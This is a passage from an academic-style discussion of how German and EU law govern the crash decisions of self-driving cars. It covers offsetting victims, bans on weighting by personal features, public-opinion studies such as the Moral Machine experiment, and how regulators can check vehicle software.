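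Comparing probabilities fits most crashes better than the image of an execution does. But Kirchmair also suggests that the state's duty to protect life may favour the larger group even when death in the smaller group is almost certain. In that case he can no longer rely on uncertainty, and his argument depends on the community of risk. That community exists only if its members actually share the risk, so he too needs something like the Commission's condition.

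### Hilgendorf's lesser wrong

Hilgendorf, who chaired the Commission's group on unavoidable harm, makes the most interesting attempt to keep both parts of rule 9. In his chapter of the 2017 collection, he imagines a car racing towards three badly injured people on the road, while a fourth person leans against a post at the roadside. If a human driver swerved and killed the fourth person, necessity would not justify it. Hilgendorf writes that saving even 100,000 lives could not make it lawful to kill one innocent person.

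Yet Hilgendorf finds it just as unacceptable to ignore how many people die. He imagines a misanthropic developer whose software always kills as many people as possible, and a "Bavaria-friendly" algorithm that kills as few as possible south of the river Main and as many as possible north of it. Anyone who believes that numbers are morally irrelevant would have no grounds to object to either. Hilgendorf therefore proposes a gradation within wrongdoing (*Abstufung im Unrecht*). Killing the one person remains unlawful, but engineers should design the car to keep the number of victims as low as possible.

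Hilgendorf's examples do not fully support his argument. As he notes, the Bavarian algorithm may offend us mainly because it treats people differently according to where they are. The example of the misanthropic developer shows that it is wrong to *seek* more deaths, but a car that always brakes in its lane does not seek them. Hilgendorf's proposal is still clearer than the Commission's text, because he says openly that software should choose between wrongs. Its weakness is that engineers would instruct the car to kill a person at the roadside who was safe and has a right not to be killed.

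### Does software that minimises harm already offset?

A car's software has to identify what is in front of the car before it can choose a path. Chan and colleagues examined this step in a neural network that labels camera images. Suppose the network assigns a 60% probability that a patch of the image is street and 40% that it is a dog. The usual rule chooses the more likely label, street, which treats all mistakes as equally bad. If overlooking a dog is twice as bad as detecting one that is not there, the expected loss is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for "street" and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for "dog", so the software should choose "dog".

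The researchers collected 5,045 answers in an online survey that asked the public how bad various mistakes were. They then tested the answers on a standard set of street images. Within the distance a car needs to stop from 50 km/h, the usual rule missed 18.9% of people. With the ratings from participants who imagined themselves as passengers, the figure fell to 13.5%, or 211 fewer people. But the precision of the label "human" fell by 3.2 percentage points, so the software labeled other things as human more often. The test covered only one kind of camera software, and real cars also have radar and other sensors that can correct its mistakes.

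Setting a car to brake more readily for possible pedestrians lowers the risk to pedestrians but may slightly raise the risk to people in cars, since a car that brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there may be hit from behind. This can hardly count as offsetting in the sense of rule 9, because every setting, including the usual one, balances these risks in some way. It may still fail the equal-risk condition, which, taken literally, rules out settings that the ban on offsetting would allow.

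The software that plans the car's path also balances risks on ordinary journeys. In *Künstliche Moral im dynamischen Risikomanagement*, Adler regards the way it balances them as part of its "artificial morality" and as clearly different from the handling of dilemmas. The European expert group, however, doubted that anyone can identify the boundary between the two.

An example from *Tod durch Algorithmus?* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 2019) shows why. Three pedestrians are on the road and one is on the pavement. If the car swerves onto the pavement, the person there has a 55% chance of dying. Von Ungern-Sternberg does not specify the risk to the three on the road, so suppose that each has a 20% chance of dying if the car stays in its lane. Staying means 0.6 expected deaths and swerving means 0.55, so software that minimises expected deaths will swerve.

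If the three risks are independent, there is a 49% chance that somebody dies if the car stays in its lane. Swerving avoids the possibility of several deaths, but it raises the chance of a death to 55% and gives a person who was safe a less than even chance of survival. The car swerves because its software adds up the risks, and a reduction of 20 percentage points for each of three people outweighs an increase of 55 points for one. This looks very much like offsetting, although the software has compared only probabilities. The Commission does not say how high a risk must be before imposing it on someone amounts to sacrificing him.

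Engineers can avoid this result by giving weight to the person worst off, as some of the planners discussed earlier do. A planner that considered only the worst-off person would stay in the lane, where nobody's risk exceeds 20%. Engineers could also forbid the car to endanger anyone who was safe. But they could not rely on the equal-risk condition to detect the problem, because testers would check that condition by simulating many journeys and calculating the risk to each kind of road user. A planner could pass this test and still occasionally swerve onto the pavement, as long as it lowered pedestrians' risk on their other journeys by more than the swerves raised it.

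## Personal features, uninvolved parties and what became law

Rule 9 also bans any distinction between potential victims by personal features, and it forbids people who create traffic risks from sacrificing people who had no part in them. German law adopted a narrower ban on distinguishing by personal features. It protects uninvolved people differently from the Commission's rule and leaves out the ban on offsetting victims against one another.

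### Worth and vulnerability

The ban on using personal features to decide whom to spare rests on the equal worth of every life. A car that spared a child because she had more years left to live would treat her life as worth more than an adult's. The Commission lists features only as examples, so the ban must also cover others, such as skin colour.

A programmer may want to use age or sex for a different reason, which is to predict who will survive. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, proposed a simple formula for choosing a path when a crash is unavoidable:

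f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

For each path, the software lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the severity of each by its probability, and adds up the results. It then takes the path with the lowest total. Goodall, an American transport researcher, considers estimating the probabilities the hardest part technically and assigning the severities the hardest part morally. In his example, a bus swerves into a self-driving car's lane on a bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on or try to squeeze past. He asks whether it matters how many passengers the bus carries and whether they are adults or children.

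Personal features can enter this formula in two places. A programmer who counts a child's death as worse than an adult's changes the severity, which rule 9 clearly bans. But age and sex also affect the probability of dying. In *Injury Vulnerability and Effectiveness of Occupant Protection Technologies for Older Occupants and Women* (2013), Charles Kahane, a statistician at the American road safety agency NHTSA, compared people in physically similar crashes. He estimated that an adult's risk of death rises by about 3% with each year of age, and that a woman's risk is about 17% higher than that of a man of the same age.

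Software that gives every life equal weight can still select victims by age and sex. Suppose a self-driving lorry has to hit one of two identical cars at the same speed. One driver is 30 and has a 10% chance of dying if hit. The other is 70 and, by Kahane's estimate, has a chance of about 33% (10% × 1.03⁴⁰, ignoring sex). Such software will always hit the younger driver. If the drivers are a man and a woman of 30, with risks of 10% and 11.7%, it will always hit the man.

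Read literally, rule 9 also bans this, because it prohibits any distinction by personal features, whatever the purpose. The ban then leads to more deaths, since a lorry that chose between the 30-year-old and the 70-year-old at random would cause about 0.22 expected deaths instead of 0.10. The Commission does not mention this drawback, but European law accepts a similar one elsewhere. In 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled that insurers may not charge men and women different premiums, even where statistics show that their risks differ.

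### Helmets, wheelchairs and children

Under rule 5, cars should spare vulnerable road users, so they have to distinguish a pedestrian from a lorry. This is compatible with rule 9 because being on foot is not a lasting personal characteristic, and almost everyone is a pedestrian at times.

Software that used Goodall's formula would steer towards a cyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because the helmet makes that cyclist more likely to survive. This would penalise the cyclist for being careful. The ban on personal features does not prevent this, because a helmet is not a personal feature. The Commission's condition that a programme must reduce everyone's risk equally might prevent it, since people who wear helmets would benefit less from the software than others would.

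A wheelchair is both a means of transport and a sign of someone's physical constitution. Software that recognises wheelchairs so that the car leaves more room when overtaking serves rule 5. If it used the same information to decide whom to hit, it would break rule 9, even if the aim was to spare wheelchair users.

Rule 9 applies only once an accident is unavoidable. Before that, a car may take age into account, and German traffic law even requires drivers to be especially careful around children and older people. Planning software that weighs risks continuously has no obvious moment at which to stop considering age. Engineers could address this by using age only to set speed and distance, and by giving the part of the software that chooses emergency manoeuvres only broad classes such as "pedestrian" and "cyclist".

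A car programmed to ignore age may still be more dangerous to children. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight pedestrian detection systems and found them about 20% more accurate for adults than for children. Better detection would help these children, but a ban on weighting lives by age would not, because a manufacturer whose car fails to detect a child has not weighed her life against anyone's.

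### What the public would choose

The best-known evidence on public opinion conflicts with the ban. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad and colleagues reported almost 40 million decisions made on a website by visitors from 233 countries and territories. Each scenario showed a self-driving car that could not avoid killing someone, and the visitor chose who would die. Differences between the characters included their number, age, sex, fitness, social status and whether they were crossing legally. People most strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries.

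Awad and colleagues themselves pointed out the conflict with rule 9. They thought governments should be ready to explain a rule that treats a child and a pensioner alike, but did not conclude that governments must follow public opinion.

The experiment's design probably exaggerated the conflict. Visitors had to choose one side and could not ask the car to ignore age. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, added the option of treating both sides equally, and most people chose it. Someone who picks the child when forced to choose may therefore still support rule 9. The visitors were also volunteers, many of them young, male and university-educated. They were told exactly who would die, information that no car has.

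In *Human Decisions in Moral Dilemmas Are Largely Described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), participants drove a car in virtual reality and had to choose between two lanes with people in them. The researchers varied the number and age of these people and placed some of them on a pavement. In one condition, drivers could also sacrifice themselves. Participants mostly saved the larger number, and the other factors had only a limited influence. Being on the pavement therefore protected people less than the last sentence of rule 9 would suggest. But the participants knew that nobody would really die, and choices in a simulator cannot settle what a manufacturer may do to real people.

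Surveys can show whether people will accept a rule or buy a car that follows it, but they cannot refute the principle of equal worth, because constitutional rights exist partly to protect people whom a majority would sacrifice.

A better argument for considering age does not depend on surveys. Most people are first young and later old, whereas nobody can expect to be both a man and a woman in turn. A programme that spared the young would lower everyone's risk of dying early and increase their risk of being killed only when they are old. Many people might accept this exchange in advance, much as the Commission expects them to accept general programming that reduces the number of people hurt. However, people who are already old when the programme starts would face the higher risk without having had the benefit. The Federal Constitutional Court's ruling on hijacked planes is also an obstacle,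 because the court held that a person's dignity does not depend on how long they have left to live.

### Who counts as uninvolved

The last sentence of rule 9 concerns a person's part in the danger. In section 1.7 of its report, the Commission considers the people in the car and rejects a duty on the driver or user to give up their own life for others, as incompatible with individual dignity. Protecting oneself therefore does not automatically rank below protecting uninvolved people. But the Commission adds that, as a rule (*grundsätzlich*), those who take part in the risks of mobility may not sacrifice uninvolved people.

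The argument that nobody knows the victims in advance is weak here. When engineers program a car to drive off a cliff to save people on the road, they know the victim will be whoever is inside. The Commission itself says the driver's or user's role is fixed beforehand.

The two statements in section 1.7 are compatible if what matters is whom the car turns against. Suppose a lorry is coming towards a self-driving car, which can save its passenger only by swerving onto the pavement and killing a pedestrian. This would sacrifice an uninvolved person, so the car must not do it. On the Commission's cliff road, swerving would kill the passenger, who has no duty to die for the children. The car may therefore brake and stay on the road, even if it hits them. The Commission does not say whether staying on the road would count as sacrificing the children. If it would, the car would not be allowed either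 to leave the road or to stay on it.

The Commission does not define "uninvolved". The clearest case is a pedestrian on the pavement. A pedestrian crossing the road takes part in traffic but endangers hardly anyone else. A cyclist endangers pedestrians, though far less than a car does. If "risks of mobility" means the general danger from motor vehicles, pedestrians are uninvolved and cyclists probably are too. This reading would be easy to implement in a car. If the phrase means the danger in the particular emergency, a pedestrian who steps out against a red light is involved, while a motorist waiting at the lights is not.

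In *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (2022), Kriebitz, Max and former Commission member Lütge discuss a car that must hit either a jaywalker or someone who is obeying the law. They doubt that obeying the law in a given situation is a personal characteristic comparable to age or ethnicity. If it is not, the ban on personal features does not protect the jaywalker, and the rule on uninvolved people may count against her.

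Taking fault into account would reintroduce age as a factor, because German civil law generally does not hold children under ten responsible for accidents with motor vehicles. A car that spared blameless people would have to estimate whether the person who ran into the road was nine or nineteen, and treat them differently as a result. This is a good reason to prefer the general reading, which requires no judgement about fault.

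Passengers in robotaxis are the hardest case. They do not steer or control the speed or the software, but they ordered the trip, and the car is on the road for their benefit. The Commission mentions "users" alongside drivers, which suggests that it regards them as involved. This is a weak reason to put them at a disadvantage, especially a child whose parents put her in the car. The company that runs the service contributes more to the risk but is never in the vehicle. If the robotaxi is empty, the problem does not arise, because rule 7 requires the car to damage itself rather than hurt someone.

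### What parliament adopted

The government began selecting which of the commission's principles to make law in its action plan of August 2017. The plan's introduction repeated the ban on offsetting victims against one another and the protection of uninvolved people. At the end, the plan listed three principles that the government intended to make binding: avoiding dilemma situations as far as possible, giving priority to preventing injuries to people over damage to property, and not classifying people by personal features. The list left out both the ban on offsetting and the protection of uninvolved people. The government also promised to continue studying dilemmas, with support from a public institution.

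The Autonomous Driving Act followed in July 2021. Under Section 1e(2) no. 2 of the Road Traffic Act, as worded in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), a driverless vehicle needs an accident-avoidance system that

- is designed to avoid and reduce damage,
- considers the importance of different legal interests if it must harm one of them, with human life as the highest priority, and
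- provides for "no further weighting" by personal features if it must endanger one human life or another.

In its official reasons, the government repeats the Commission's examples of personal features and cites the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and life. It agrees with the Commission that nobody can regulate every dilemma individually. The Commission concluded from this, in rule 8, that there is no clear general norm for genuine dilemmas. The government instead considers an abstract general rule more suitable, because such a rule can set a framework for the parameters that engineers program.

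The statutory ban is narrower than rule 9. It applies only when human lives are in danger, whereas the Commission's ban covers every unavoidable accident. The statute's wording would not cover a choice between breaking a child's leg and breaking an adult's. The statutory ban also applies only to driverless vehicles in approved areas, not to cars in which a driver must be ready to take over.

Parliament did not say whether a car may weigh lives by number. A manufacturer that wants to save the larger group could appeal to the duty to reduce damage, and could argue that "no *further* weighting" by personal features leaves room for weighting by number. But "further" may only mean that once a car has put life above property, it must not go on to rank the people. Kriebitz and colleagues find it plausible that the Act follows the Commission and the Federal Constitutional Court in rejecting the offsetting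 of lives. But the government knew of the Commission's ban and did not propose it, so its silence is weak evidence for either view. Kriebitz and colleagues ask for a clear statement and want the public sector, not companies, to decide.

The Act expressly protects uninvolved people in one situation. Every driverless vehicle has a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the driving system or approve a manoeuvre remotely. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger road users or uninvolved people, the car must not carry it out and must bring itself into a safe state. This rule stops the supervisor from sacrificing a bystander, but it does not cover what the car does by itself just before a crash.

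### People inside and outside the car

In October 2016, while the Commission was at work, the Mercedes manager Christoph von Hugo told the magazine *Car and Driver* that the company's self-driving cars would save the people inside. After a public outcry, Mercedes's parent company, Daimler, declared that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh human lives.

The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022) now forbids the policy that von Hugo had described. If a car can save its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of other road users or uninvolved third parties, the protection of those people must not rank below that of the occupants. The rule was already in the ministry's draft for the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, titled *Verordnung zur Regelung des Betriebs von Kraftfahrzeugen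 mit automatisierter und autonomer Fahrfunktion* (2022). The rule is in an annex, and in its reasons for the annexes the ministry says only that they specify technical and organisational requirements. It does not mention Mercedes there, so a direct link is conjecture. The rule remained unchanged when parliament amended the ordinance in May 2026.

The ordinance differs from rule 9 in how it treats sacrificing pedestrians and passengers. If a car can save its passenger from a lorry only by killing a pedestrian on the pavement, rule 9 forbids it to swerve. Software that chose at random which of the two to save would arguably comply with the ordinance because it would not rank the pedestrian lower, although most German criminal lawyers would still regard the killing as unlawful. The ordinance also does not forbid manufacturers to program cars always to sacrifice the passenger, but in section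 1.7 the Commission rejected a duty to do so.

This matters most for people who use robotaxis and shuttle buses. When the government proposed the Act, it did not expect private citizens to own driverless vehicles in the foreseeable future. The occupants will therefore usually be passengers with no control over how the operator's software treats them.

The ordinance also gives road users and uninvolved third parties the same protection, so it matters less who counts as uninvolved. It requires cars to avoid collisions by emergency braking, or by swerving if this endangers nobody. It does not require them to swerve towards one person to save others.

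The European Union adopted similar rules in August 2022, in Annex II of Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on the approval of fully automated vehicles. The regulation bans weighting by personal characteristics when human lives are at risk, and does not allow cars to prioritize their occupants over people outside. It also calls on manufacturers to consider how vulnerable road users are, which resembles rule 5.

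| | Commission (2017) | Road Traffic Act (2021) | Ordinance (2022) | EU regulation (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal features | No distinction in any unavoidable accident | No weighting when lives are at risk | Applies the Act's rule | No weighting when lives are at risk |
| Offsetting victims | Banned | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Reducing the number of people hurt | May be justifiable | No express rule | No express rule | No express rule |
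| Occupants and people outside | Occupants need not come last | No rule | People outside may not rank lower | People outside may not rank lower |
| Uninvolved people | Others may not sacrifice them | Car must refuse remote orders that endanger them | Same protection as road users | No separate rule |

### Checking the software

A manufacturer must declare to the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) that its vehicle meets the requirements of the Act. When Germany passed the Act, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which writes international vehicle regulations, was still working on rules for automated cars. The government therefore decided that, for a transitional period, the manufacturer's declaration would be enough for any requirement the KBA could not yet test.

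The KBA can demand access to a manufacturer's software and algorithms, and must withdraw the permit if a vehicle no longer complies. It would easily find a line of code that gave children extra weight, but would have much more difficulty finding the same preference in a neural network that had learned it from examples of human driving. Inspectors would have to simulate many accidents, change only the age of the people in them and see whether the car behaved differently.

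Under the 2021 bill, the vehicle's keeper must store data on accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves, including speed, acceleration and the software version. The bill's list does not include how the car classified the people around it or which other paths it considered. From these data alone, an investigator could establish how fast the car was going when it hit a child, but not whether its software had recognised her as a child.
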